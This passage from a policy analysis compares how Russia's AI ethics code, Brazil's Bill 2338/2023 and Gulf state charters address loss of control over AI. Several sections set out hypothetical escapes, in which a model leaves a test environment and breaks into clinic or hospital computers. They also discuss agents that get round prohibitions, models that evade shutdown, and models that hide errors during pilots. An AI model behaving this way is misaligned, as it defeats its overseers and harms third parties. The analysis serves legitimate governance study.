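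They also limited it to AI "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". This exclusion is common in AI ethics codes and laws, but it is more damaging here because a state that controlled strong AI would very probably want it for defence. *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin held a Kremlin meeting on linking AI to national defence in April 2026. He demanded that Russia fully develop and train its own foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products) independently of foreign software libraries. If one of those models went to the defence ministry, clause 2.9 would stop applying to it just as the state began to exercise serious control over it. Russia has also voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so an international rule is unlikely to fill the gap soon.

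Under clause 3.1, signatories should provide "comprehensive human supervision of any AIS". However, the extent of supervision depends on the system's purpose, and people need to be able to cancel or prevent its decisions only "where reasonably applicable". Some such qualification is unavoidable, since nobody wants a person to approve each message that a spam filter blocks. But the developer judges what is reasonable, and could most easily argue that human cancellation is impractical for a very capable system that works much faster than its overseers.

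Clause 3.1 also concerns "socially and legally significant decisions and actions". A refused loan or a denied benefit clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a model copying itself to another server does. The clause seems to have been written with passive loss of control in mind, and clause 3.2 supports this reading. Under clause 3.2, signatories should not hand over responsible moral choice to an AI system, and a person or organisation must always answer for the consequences of what the system does.

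The Russian code is better suited to loss of control than the Indian guidelines in one respect, because it asks signatories to consider possible risks as well as known ones. It also asks them to weigh how large a threat could become in the long term, as well as how probable it is. The Indian committee told regulators to concentrate on real and present harm. A developer who took the Russian provision seriously would test for attempts to evade shutdown before any model had made one outside a laboratory. For critical applications, the code encourages a risk assessment by a neutral third party or an official body in special cases. However, it exempts assessments that would harm the system's performance or information security or expose trade secrets, and a reluctant company could nearly always cite one of these grounds.

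### The signatories and the commission

The code has 1,294 signatories, according to its website. It had about 30 in the early months, and 423 organisations, almost a third of the present total, joined at a single technology congress. The signatories include technology and telecommunications companies, medical technology firms, universities and research institutes. Foreign signatories include several Belarusian organisations, 15 companies that signed at a Russia–Africa forum, and 33 organisations from 22 countries that signed on another occasion.

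The number of signatories shows respectable support for AI ethics in general, but it is weak evidence of support for clause 2.9, because very few of them could build general AI. A regional university or a maker of software for reading X-rays gives up nothing by promising to cooperate against the threats of strong AI. The promise matters for a handful of developers, most prominently Sberbank and Yandex.

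Employees of both companies sit on the commission that implements the code, and its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. The other members come mainly from universities, technology companies, industry associations and the legal profession, along with an official from the government's Analytical Centre. The commission reviews applications to join and maintains the register of signatories. It has no power to inspect laboratories or stop projects. A complaint under clause 2.9 against the most advanced Russian developers would therefore go to a body that is chaired by a Sberbank executive and cannot compel them to comply.

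None of the recommendations, published answers or working groups on the commission's website is about general AI or self-improvement. The recommendations cover self-driving cars, digital services, digital simulations and the transparency of algorithms. The answers to frequent questions deal with whether people should always know they are talking to an AI and whether they can trust AI-powered search. Four of the seven working groups are devoted to medicine, education, justice and journalism.

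The remaining groups could take up the subject. One develops methods of assessing risk, another collects good practice, and a third assesses whether signatories comply with the code. Without new powers, the third group could ask the few signatories that train large models whether they use those models to develop new ones, and what they would do if a model began to resist correction. The answers would be the first evidence that clause 2.9 has any effect.

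The Alliance has meanwhile worked to extend the code's international reach. An expert council with 40 members from 23 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia, is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret the ethical principles of AI. This makes sense for questions on which societies differ, such as privacy or the use of AI in schools, but culture seems to have little bearing on whether an engineer can shut down a model.

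The Bank of Russia, the central bank, published its own ethics code for financial firms in July 2025. The code is also advisory and covers matters such as fairness and transparency towards customers. It would apply to a bank's lending model but has little bearing on general AI.

### Strong AI in the state's own plans

Since the Alliance left strong AI to the state, the state's plans for it matter more than the code does. Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, two years before the code. The strategy made creating strong AI one of the aims of fundamental research, but warned that success could have negative as well as positive consequences because of the social and technological changes that come with AI. It was more specific about the aim than about the danger. Its research priorities included algorithms that learn autonomously and adapt to new tasks, while the warning did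 not explain how harm might occur or make any ministry responsible for preventing it.

The same strategy has a principle of safety, which rules out using AI to harm people deliberately and calls for reducing the risk of negative consequences. The first part is about misuse. The second is so broad that it could cover anything from a minor equipment fault to loss of control.

A revision in February 2024 updated the strategy to cover large generative models and set targets for adopting AI across the economy. It defined strong AI as AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people, and adapt to changing conditions without human involvement. Russian scientists are therefore expected to build AI that is in part independent of people. This does not make the goal illegitimate, since any useful agent has to adapt to some extent without asking for help. But the revision would have been a good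 place to say how much independence is too much and who should decide.

The Ministry of Digital Development drafted a new concept for AI regulation in 2025, to run until 2030. (The Alliance's drafters took into account an earlier concept, on AI and robotics, among other documents.) The ministry preferred incentives and self-regulation to broad prohibitions. This makes the ethics code more important, because a government that relies on self-regulation needs the industry's own rules to work.

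At a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed another update of the strategy, to cover the period to 2036 (Prime, *Putin Proposed Updating the National AI Strategy*, 2026). He also discussed the need for better legal regulation (Shilova, *Putin Spoke at the "Journey into the World of Artificial Intelligence" Conference*, 2026), giving several reasons that concern quite different dangers.

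### A tool in human hands

Sberbank organises the annual conference, known in English as AI Journey. Speaking about safety, Putin said that growing autonomy and the emergence of AI agents could make AI "an even more powerful tool in human hands", for creation or for harm, including in the military sphere. RIA Novosti's report, *AI Could Become an Even More Powerful Weapon in Human Hands, Putin Said* (2026), uses "weapon" (*oruzhie*) in the headline and "tool" (*orudie*) in the quotation. The two Russian words are nearly identical.

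Whichever word he used, Putin was describing misuse by a person who controls the technology. Some researchers worry about greater autonomy because it may leave AI under nobody's control, whereas Putin described greater autonomy as increasing the power of whoever controls AI.

Putin's examples were also mostly about misuse. According to *Putin: Incidents Involving AI Are Increasing* (Rutkovskaya, 2026), he said that incidents involving AI were rising sharply worldwide and that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. He wanted effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses.

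Putin said that AI's access to data, systems and resources could create additional threats. Life.ru's *Putin Warned of AI's Ability to Amplify Human Errors and Malice* (2026) warns that an AI with unrestricted access to information systems would multiply the effects of human mistakes and malicious acts. The International AI Safety Report lists the same kind of access among the conditions that would allow loss of control. A hospital that limited what its AI systems could reach would gain some protection against careless employees, criminals and misaligned models, so a government can adopt this precaution without deciding which of these threats concerns it most.

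### Agents that get round prohibitions

Putin came much closer to addressing loss of control when he spoke about AI agents. He called for rules that limit their authority by specifying which steps they may not take without human control and participation. Life.ru's *Putin Called for Limits on AI Agents' Independent Actions* (2026) also quotes his warning that agents are becoming smarter and more cunning and try to get round certain prohibitions.

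Here the system is doing something that the people in charge of it have forbidden, and no criminal is involved. Evading human restrictions is part of the strict definition's first factor, the capability to undermine control. Putin did not mention that people might be unable to regain control, so he described only the beginning of the risk, though more plainly than the Indian minister has.

The setting was more mundane, since Balakirev (2026), in *Putin Spoke of the Need to Separate Tasks for AI and Humans*, places the remark next to a proposal for mechanisms to conclude and carry out transactions with the help of AI. Commercial law routinely deals with limits on an agent's authority, because a company has to know whether its representative can bind it to a contract. A rule of this kind might let an AI agent negotiate the price of a steel shipment but require an employee to sign the contract.

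Such a rule would be useful, but it would face the difficulty that Putin mentioned, because an agent that gets round prohibitions can get round a list of forbidden steps. He told his listeners to bear this in mind but, in the press accounts, proposed no remedy. The obvious one is to enforce the list somewhere the agent cannot reach. For example, a payment system could refuse any large transfer that lacked a code from an employee's separate device, whatever the agent had been told or had decided. Legislators would need to require this kind of enforcement as well as list the forbidden steps, and the enforcement is the more important part.

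Putin also said Russia should build its defences without excessive bans or attempts to block technologies, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Putin Ordered Protection for Russians from AI Threats* (2026). His broader aim, according to Sputnik International's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), is for AI to reach every area of the economy and of people's lives. Protection and widespread adoption are compatible if the limits on agents are few and well enforced, but they conflict if ministries come under pressure to put agents into every office before anyone has worked out the limits.

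The public may be more cautious. Lenta.ru's *Putin Warned of Risks Linked to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a survey in which 80% of Russians thought AI should help people with important questions, such as those in medicine or finance, but not make the decision for them. The most dramatic language of the day came from Patriarch Kirill of the Russian Orthodox Church, who saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI, according to a headline beside RBK's *Putin Recalled "Black October" When Speaking of AI Regulation* (2026).

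### The button abroad

Putin said Russia must not find itself in a position where a foreign government or company presses a button and everything stops working. He said it would be no less dangerous if outsiders began covertly using a program in their own interests. Kommersant's *Putin: AI Must Not Be Used Against Russia* (2026) quotes him connecting this to the departure of foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position.

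This is a worry about sovereign control, and a realistic one given what happened to Russian users of Western software after 2022. It is nearly the reverse of a worry about loss of control, because the off switch Putin described works but Russia does not control it.

In the same speech, he argued that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. He responded by supporting Russian models and asking scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training them.

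Putin also said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, according to RT's *Putin: Russia Must Itself Control the Safety of Domestic AI Models* (2026). "Behaviour" could include whether a model deceives its overseers. But in a speech so concerned with foreign influence, it more probably means whether the model gives answers the state approves of, and the emphasis is on Russia doing the checking itself.

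The checks could still be useful, because an institute with the staff, computing power and access to test a model's opinions on history could use that access to test whether the model evades shutdown. Shutdown tests are harder and require different expertise, but getting access to the developer is a large part of the problem, and India's AI Safety Institute has no authority to require it. If the new strategy created a state testing body, a single line in its mandate covering shutdown tests would make a considerable difference.

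Putin had taken a more international approach in early October at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy forum. According to Life.ru's summary, he proposed international rules for the use of AI and argued that countries should prepare them in advance because the technology is developing too fast for anyone to predict its consequences easily. This is a good argument for precaution and would support a treaty on loss of control, though nothing in the summary indicates that he had one in mind. According to a headline from the state broadcaster on 1 October, he called "digital totalitarianism" a dead end for humanity, which is a concern about how people use AI.

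The autumn statements are mainly about sovereign control and misuse, except for the remark about cunning agents. That remark is significant because a president who wants AI everywhere acknowledged the problem at an industry event, which makes it somewhat safer politically for Russian officials to work on it. So far, the government has not assigned the problem to a ministry, set a deadline or specified a test.

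### An escape in Moscow

Suppose a Russian company is evaluating a new model in Moscow, and the model gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a clinic in Kazan. Clause 2.9 of the ethics code should be the relevant one, but it would apply only if the model counted as strong AI, and the code contains no test for that. The developer could argue that an agent built for cybersecurity is not strong AI. It could also argue that the state controls the *use* of strong AI, and that this was an experiment.

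Clauses 2.3, 2.4 and 3.2 fit better. Under clause 2.3, signatories should take measures against morally unacceptable consequences that they can reasonably foresee, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. Clause 2.4 extends to testing, but it concerns systems capable of "purposefully" causing harm, and whether a model has purposes is debatable. Clause 3.2 would prevent the company from blaming the model. Clause 2.7, on information security, does not help because it is meant to protect AI systems from outside interference, and the threat here comes from the AI system itself.

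None of this would oblige the company to tell the clinic, because developers are only encouraged to inform one another of critical vulnerabilities, and the clinic is not a developer. The clinic could complain to the commission, which promises to review such messages and reply. A 2017 law on critical information infrastructure, which covers health care, does create a binding duty to report computer incidents to the authorities, but as in India, that duty falls on the organisation affected.

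Stopping the test would be easier in Russia than in most countries. The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, and few Russian companies would refuse an instruction from the security services. The state would therefore have the authority that clause 2.9 assigns to it even without the clause. But it has no procedure for deciding when to use that authority, and no guarantee that officials would hear about the escape in time. It might also lack the practical means to stop the model if the model had copied itself to computers outside the company's reach.

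If the company were testing the model for the defence ministry, the code would not apply, and the clinic might never learn what had happened.

A clinic in Kazakhstan would be in a weaker position than one in Kazan, because the Russian reporting law would not cover it and its own government would have to raise the matter with Moscow. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan joined Putin at the conference on 26 November, so the two governments at least discuss AI at the highest level. An agreement to warn each other of such escapes would be a modest start on the international rules Putin asked for in October.

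If the escaped model came from California, Russia would have less influence than India would. The leading American AI companies do not offer their services in Russia, so Russia has no market access to withdraw, and relations between the two governments make informal help unlikely. The protection of critical infrastructure that Putin called for might still keep the model out of the clinic. Although he was talking about hackers, that makes it the part of his speech with the most immediate value against loss of control.

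## Human oversight and prohibited uses: Brazil

Russia's ethics code applies only to those who sign it, and India's guidelines are advisory. Brazil's Senate chose legislation, and on 10 December 2024 it passed Bill 2338/2023, which would set general rules for AI that regulators would enforce. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, had introduced the bill in May 2023 after a commission of jurists spent a year on a draft. The Senate did not hold a roll call, but the news site Congresso em Foco names three senators who declared their opposition, so later descriptions of the vote as unanimous are not quite right. The bill is now before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

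The approved text (National Congress of Brazil, 2024) defines 30 terms, but not loss of control. The senators approached the problem through human oversight, a requirement that a person can review, override or stop an AI system's decisions in a given use. If the oversight works, people arguably have not lost control, but that depends on which systems the senators placed under oversight and at what stage.

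### Sorting AI by use

The bill sorts AI systems mainly by use. It would ban uses of "excessive risk". Companies involved in high-risk uses would have to test their systems, keep records and assess the effects on fundamental rights. Other uses would carry lighter duties.

Article 13 would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or using AI for these purposes:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others, including by exploiting their vulnerabilities
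- predicting from people's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit crimes
- producing or spreading material that depicts the sexual abuse of children
- scoring citizens' social behaviour to decide their access to public services, where the state does this illegitimately or disproportionately
- autonomous weapons
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with several exceptions for the police and courts

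The first three prohibitions depend on the purpose of the system. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights groups, objected in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) that intention is subjective and hard to prove. Its example was a tool that generates abuse material although nobody built it to do so. The wording has the same weakness for loss of control, because a developer would have a good defence if its misaligned model manipulated users and nobody had intended it to.

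The high-risk list has 12 entries, including university admissions, hiring, welfare benefits, emergency calls, medical diagnosis, policing and border control. Most concern decisions about individual people. The entry most relevant to loss of control covers AI used as a safety device in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks. It applies only if the system is decisive for the outcome and poses a significant risk to people and essential services. A general-purpose coding agent with access to a water company's network would probably fall outside the entry.

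The bill would address loss of control most directly by letting regulators add new uses to the high-risk list. A use would have to meet only one of ten criteria, which include how reversible the damage is, whether a system's opacity significantly hinders "its control or supervision", and a high potential for systemic damage, for example to cybersecurity. A regulator worried about agents with access to outside systems could classify that use as high risk after public participation and an analysis of the likely impact, without going back to Congress.

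The regulator might struggle to learn which systems to worry about. Pacheco's original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), required an initial risk assessment of every AI system. Under the Senate's version, most companies "may" carry one out, which counts as good practice. Senator Eduardo Gomes explained in *Complementação de Voto*, his report on the final amendments, that he had relaxed the assessment rules out of respect for economic freedom.

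### Weapons without a human decision

The ban on autonomous weapons is the bill's strictest rule on human control. It covers systems that, once activated, "can select and attack targets without additional human intervention". Pacheco's bill did not include them in its list of banned uses. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) complained that the draft then before the Senate was surprisingly permissive about such weapons. The version that passed prohibits even developing them.

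However, Article 1 exempts AI that is "developed and used solely and exclusively for national defense purposes". This appears to exempt the armed forces, the most likely users of autonomous weapons, from the ban. The ban would still apply if a police force or a mine's security company bought an armed drone able to choose its own targets. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, accepted that defence needs its own legal regime but argued that development should still have limits. It proposed wording modelled on Brazil's data protection law, which also exempts defence but still refers to due process and basic principles.

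The bill defines autonomous weapons by the absence of a human decision about each attack. Such a weapon is not necessarily out of control, since a drone that destroys exactly the vehicles its commander had in mind is working as intended. No other prohibition in the bill depends on the absence of a human decision, so the senators were willing to outlaw a technology for lack of human control only where the system is built to attack.

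### Supervision of high-risk systems

Under Article 8, human supervision of high-risk systems aims to prevent or minimise risks to people's rights and freedoms, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. Supervisors must be able to "understand, interpret, decide and intervene", and to prioritise irreversible effects. This goes further than the Indian committee's call for a person who can review and override, because it also requires the understanding a supervisor needs to know when to override.

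Such a rule arguably covers loss of control in substance. If every dangerous system had a competent supervisor with a working means of intervention, people could always regain control, and the law would not need a special term for the risk. The rule is also practical because an inspector can ask a supervisor to stop the system and check whether it stops, whereas lawyers could argue for months about whether a system was "out of control".

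The argument is strongest for passive loss of control, because people affected by high-risk systems could ask for a human to review a decision. Brazil's rule for doctors is stricter. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a Federal Council of Medicine resolution, due to take effect on 26 August 2026, reserves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment for the physician and forbids AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly.

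The same approach can extend to agents. In the Brazilian chapter of the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the law firm Mansur Murad Advogados advises companies whose AI can operate software or place orders to define the limits of the AI's authority, its access permissions, prohibited actions and emergency mechanisms. An engineer worried about misaligned agents would recommend much the same, but the firm bases its advice on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the tools it chooses to use.

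But under Article 8, a company need not provide human supervision if this is "demonstrably impossible or involves disproportionate effort", in which case it must take effective alternative measures. This is a weakness for very capable systems, because the bill accepts a substitute for human supervision without addressing whether they should be deployed at all. The Indian and Russian documents have similar qualifications with the same weakness.

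Pacheco's bill was firmer on this point. It required significant human involvement and a "final human determination" where a decision was hard to reverse or could endanger life. The senators kept only the instruction to prioritise irreversible effects. Their version requires a public body to stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that an impact assessment identifies. This rule also covers private companies that run public services, but not private companies in general.

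### Systemic risk in general-purpose models

Rules about specific uses are hard to apply to a model with many different uses, so the bill has a separate section on general-purpose and generative AI. The section centers on systemic risk, which the Senate text defines as potential adverse effects of such systems "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights".

This definition concerns harm to rights and does not mention control, but it may be broad enough to cover loss of control. Brazil's constitution counts life, security and property among fundamental rights, so a model that broke into a hospital and disabled its equipment could easily qualify. The definition covers harm from any cause, so misuse, malfunction and loss of control can all count. A model that evaded its developer's instructions without yet hurting anyone could also count, because the definition includes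 potential effects, but a regulator would have to explain which rights were at stake.

The developer of a general-purpose model must assess its expected risks, including systemic risk. If it finds systemic risk, Article 30 requires it to describe the model, document how it tested for and managed reasonably foreseeable risks, and record the risks it could not remove, all before commercial release. Other duties concern training data, energy use and instructions for users. In his report, Gomes rejected amendments that would have narrowed these governance measures and confirmed that they apply to general-purpose systems with systemic risk.

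Article 30 could require developers to test for escapes from test environments, because such escapes are now foreseeable. But the senators did not name any particular test, and they qualified the duty with the words "as appropriate and technically feasible". They also did not set a level of remaining risk at which a developer must withhold its model, so as the article stands, a company could record that its model sometimes evades shutdown and then put it on sale.

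Earlier drafts of the bill went further. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) notes that Gomes removed a duty on developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks before commercial release. That duty covered rights, the environment, the integrity of information and freedom of expression, so its removal mattered more for disinformation than for loss of control. A change to the bill's principles was more relevant. Pacheco had called for precautions against systemic risks from the "unforeseen effects" of AI, which describes misalignment rather well, but the Senate's version refers only to "risks and damages".

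### A law that begins at the market

The main objection to regulating uses is that a capable model can do harm before anyone uses it. Article 1 exempts AI research, testing and development before companies put a system on the market or into service. Gomes considered this exemption broad enough and rejected an amendment to widen it. Even Coalizão Direitos na Rede relied on it, arguing that compulsory risk assessments would not hamper innovation because the law did not cover laboratory work.

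The exemption makes sense for a program that ranks job applicants, because the program harms nobody until an employer relies on it. An agent that learns to break into computers could do harm before then, and the incidents of 2026 all happened during training or testing. It is also unclear whether a developer that ran a model inside the company for months, to write code or conduct research, would be putting it into service.

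The exemption does not cover testing under real conditions, which "must comply with the provisions of this Law". None of the bill's 30 definitions explains what real conditions are.

Suppose a company in São Paulo tests a model's hacking skills in an environment the company believes is sealed, but a configuration error leaves the internet connection open and the model breaks into the computers of a hospital in Recife. The company would argue that this was a laboratory test and therefore exempt. The regulator would have the better argument in replying that the hospital was real, because the conditions of a test depend on what the model can reach, not on what the engineers believed. But the regulator would be making this argument after the escape, and until then the company would have seen no reason under the bill to assess the model, supervise it or check the connection.

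Once the law applied, Article 42 would be quite useful. It requires companies to report a "serious security incident" to the authority for their sector, including one that endangers life or causes "the interruption of the functioning of critical infrastructure operations". This duty would fall on the developer, unlike the Indian and Russian duties to report cyber incidents. It would take effect only after the authority had set a deadline and criteria for severity, and the developer would not have to tell the hospital. Article 25 can require companies to warn affected people about unexpected risks, but only for systems already on the market or in service.

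Under Brazil's bill, the authority could order the company to reverse or limit the damage. For violations of the law, it could suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently. It could also take preventive measures before finishing its investigation if it had good reason to fear irreparable harm. The bill is clearer, at least in law, about who can stop a system than the Indian guidelines or the Russian code, neither of which gives a civilian regulator the power to halt development.

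Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, and the bill also mentions a cap for companies of 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil. The hospital could also sue for compensation. Judges would have to shift the burden of proof to the other side if the way a system works made it excessively hard for the victim to prove the case. That would help the victim in a dispute over an agent whose individual steps no human directed. Companies testing products in an official sandbox would remain liable for damage to third parties, whereas the Indian committee proposed immunities for sandbox participants.

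If the test took place in California, the testing exemption and the bill's focus on AI in Brazil would both be obstacles for the regulator. The regulator would have some influence over a laboratory with Brazilian customers because it could suspend the supply of a product, a power with a firmer legal basis than the informal pressure available to India's ministry. But it would first have to show that the laboratory had broken Brazilian law.

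The test case therefore supports the objection with respect to prevention. Oversight duties would help Brazil respond to an escape but would do little to prevent one. Deputies could fix much of this with a short amendment that need not mention loss of control. They could define testing under real conditions to include any test in which a model might reach outside systems, or require developers to assess general-purpose models for systemic risk before testing their most dangerous abilities.

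The AI bill that Chile's government sent to its congress in May 2024 has the same gap. It also sorts systems by risk, from unacceptable to no evident risk, and exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. Both countries' drafters borrowed heavily from the European Union's AI Act, which has a similar exemption. Chile's bill includes a general principle that AI should work in a way that lets people control and supervise it properly. This principle comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Brazilian definitions, but the testing exemption limits it too.

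### The missed vote and the choice of regulator

The Chamber of Deputies has had plenty of time to make such changes. Its president, Hugo Motta, agreed a timetable with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for reporting on the bill. Ribeiro was to deliver his report on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber was to vote on 27 May, but neither happened. TozziniFreire attributes the delays to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar.

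On 9 June, Motta said that the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The talks matter because any bill the deputies amend has to go back to the Senate. In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

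The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted material. The deputies had not voted on it by early December, but they had passed another technology bill, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules (*Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, The Rio Times, 4 December 2026). So the Chamber is willing to regulate large technology companies when its members can agree on how.

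A second bill concerns who would enforce the rules. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies, so the senators could only authorise the government to set up a regulatory system. The government introduced its own bill, 6237/2025, on 8 December 2025, and the Chamber attached it to the main bill in March 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, it would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence to advise the president and set guidelines on economic development, digital sovereignty and social inclusion. Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would supervise everything else and could issue binding rules on reporting incidents.

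A frontier laboratory does not clearly belong to any sector, so it would probably answer to the ANPD. The agency knows how to investigate a company's handling of personal data, but testing whether a model evades shutdown takes different staff and a great deal of computing power. The government's bill gives the ANPD and the sectoral agencies a reason to acquire both, because it includes the risk of systemic harm to cybersecurity in its criteria for new high-risk categories. Much could still change because, according to Chambers, deputies have yet to settle matters including the classification of risks, the treatment of generative models and the powers of supervisors.

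### The plan and the president

Catastrophic risk is not among the government's spending priorities. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024 to 2028 envisages investing up to R$23 billion. Chambers describes its main areas as computing infrastructure, training for workers, public services, business innovation and regulatory governance. Catastrophic risk would fit best under regulatory governance. The new computers would increase Brazil's sovereign control over AI, and a public institute could use some of them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

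At the UN General Assembly in September 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned that AI was becoming concentrated among a few people and companies in even fewer countries. He called for AI that respects human rights, reflects the cultures of the Global South and serves peace instead of war. His remarks were about who controls AI and what they do with it. That concern might lead him to support strict rules for foreign laboratories, but wider ownership of AI would not make the systems easier to stop.

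On 18 March 2026 the ANPD started the first cycle of a regulatory sandbox with three companies, according to TozziniFreire. One of them, Metatext, is testing a platform for the security of autonomous agents. The others work on railway management and medical documents. The sandbox runs until December 2026, and its later cycles cover digital security. If Metatext's tests show how agents get past the limits on their access, the ANPD will have evidence for classifying such agents as high risk once a law allows it to.

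## Human control as an ethical principle: the Gulf states

Brazil's senators wrote human oversight into their bill as a duty for companies. *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the UAE Government in 2024, lists human oversight as the sixth of 12 principles and gives it one sentence, about "the irreplaceable value of human judgment and human oversight over AI".

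Gulf governments have published many principles that people should stay in charge of AI, but relatively few duties that specify who must ensure this and what they must do. Saudi Arabia has more of these duties than the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The shortage of duties matters beyond the region because both countries are building very large computing centres with American chips, and some of the world's most capable models may run there.

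### The UAE's charter and strategy

The charter states that the purpose of oversight is to correct "any errors or biases that may arise", as a bank employee does when overturning an unfair loan decision. Such oversight is less effective against a system that conceals its errors, and the charter does not mention loss of control.

Two of the charter's other principles come closer to addressing loss of control. The safety principle says AI systems should meet the highest safety standards and that the government "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". But the charter doesn't make anyone responsible for removing them, so the developer, the customer and the ministry could each wait for one of the others to act. The title of the tenth principle, "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", suggests a concern about hostile AI, but its text calls only for technology to improve people's well-being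 without compromising human security or fundamental rights, which could apply to almost any machine. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the charter as non-binding.

The emphasis on human judgement is better suited to passive loss of control. The UAE government has since tested this principle in its own Cabinet. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member from January 2026. The system has no vote, so ministers formally keep every decision. Whether they keep control in practice depends on how often they question its advice, and the charter gives them no procedure for questioning it.

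The charter supports an older document, the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, which the UAE Government launched in October 2017 and set out in more detail the following year. The strategy's main aim is economic. It estimates that automation could add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the country's output, and calls for the UAE to become a test bed for AI, where foreign companies would run pilots.

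They did acknowledge a public debate about whether AI "could take over important human decisions", such as whether to go to war or who receives medication. They replied that there was still time to shape the future, because "the actions we take today are still very much under human control". The word "still" implies that this could change. However, the sentence is about people's choices concerning AI, and it gives no reason to think that the systems themselves will stay under control. Elsewhere they complain that policy discussions of AI easily fall into "implausible science fiction".

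They preferred practical experience to speculation. Government pilot projects would reveal unintended consequences early, and officials would turn the lessons into guidelines. This should work well for problems such as a traffic system sending lorries past a school, but less well for a model able to hide what it was doing, which might behave perfectly during the pilot.

The strategy's eighth objective, on governance, is more relevant. It acknowledges that the speed and spread of research make it difficult to ensure that developers work safely, and it calls for the UAE's AI and Blockchain Council to review "global risks from AI". The UAE also wanted to help France create an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and hoped it would also lay the groundwork for enforceable regulation. The UN's scientific panel now does part of that job, but it has no regulatory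 power.

### Checkpoints for governments

In October 2024 the UAE Cabinet approved an official stance on international AI policy that the offices of an assistant foreign minister and the minister for AI had drafted together, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024). The stance, set out in the UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), does not mention loss of control either, but two of its five foreign-policy points are relevant to it.

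One point calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments ensure compliance with ethical standards and hold violators to account. This would build state control into the product, and because the standards are ethical ones, a state could equally use the checkpoints to block answers it disliked. An engineer might read a checkpoint as a place in the software where an agent has to stop and wait for permission, which would be a useful defence if the agent could not get round it. But checkpoints could also make a system less secure, because anyone who discovered the officials' way in could use it.

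The other point supports international rules to hold nations accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". Like Brazil's bans, such a rule depends on intent, so it would not cover loss of control. For example, it would not apply if a careless laboratory's model accidentally damaged a neighbouring country's power grid. The UAE's diplomats could close this gap by extending the rule to harm a state could reasonably have prevented.

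The section headed "Safety" begins with the UAE's commitment to AI "security". Its two examples are the national Cybersecurity Council and the UAE's membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a group of countries that supports the G7's work on advanced AI. *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an online summary by the UAE Government, replaces "security" with "the safety of AI use" but keeps the same examples. The G7's code of conduct for developers, which is part of the Hiroshima process, mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, so the UAE gives diplomatic support to a text that addresses loss of control more directly than its own documents do.

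The same position paper praises the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, for making its Falcon language model open source. Open models help researchers and companies that cannot afford to train their own. But once people have downloaded a model, they can keep running it, and no government can recall the copies. If the model could evade its users' control, the charter's advice to remove risky systems would come too late. The government would have to decide before release whether the model was too risky, and neither the charter nor the position paper contains a test for deciding this.

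The UAE's requirements are firmer in cybersecurity. The UAE Government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires continuous monitoring, incident reporting and forensic investigation of breaches in AI systems. These requirements concern attacks on AI. The 2026 incidents were attacks by AI, but investigators would need much the same logs and skills for both.

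### The Saudi principles

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) both regulates and promotes AI in Saudi Arabia. Its *AI Ethics Principles*, published in Arabic in September 2023, has much more specific wording on human control than the UAE's. In translation, it states that there "must be human oversight" of AI systems that make decisions with irreversible effects or decisions about preserving life. Brazil's senators removed a similar provision from their bill.

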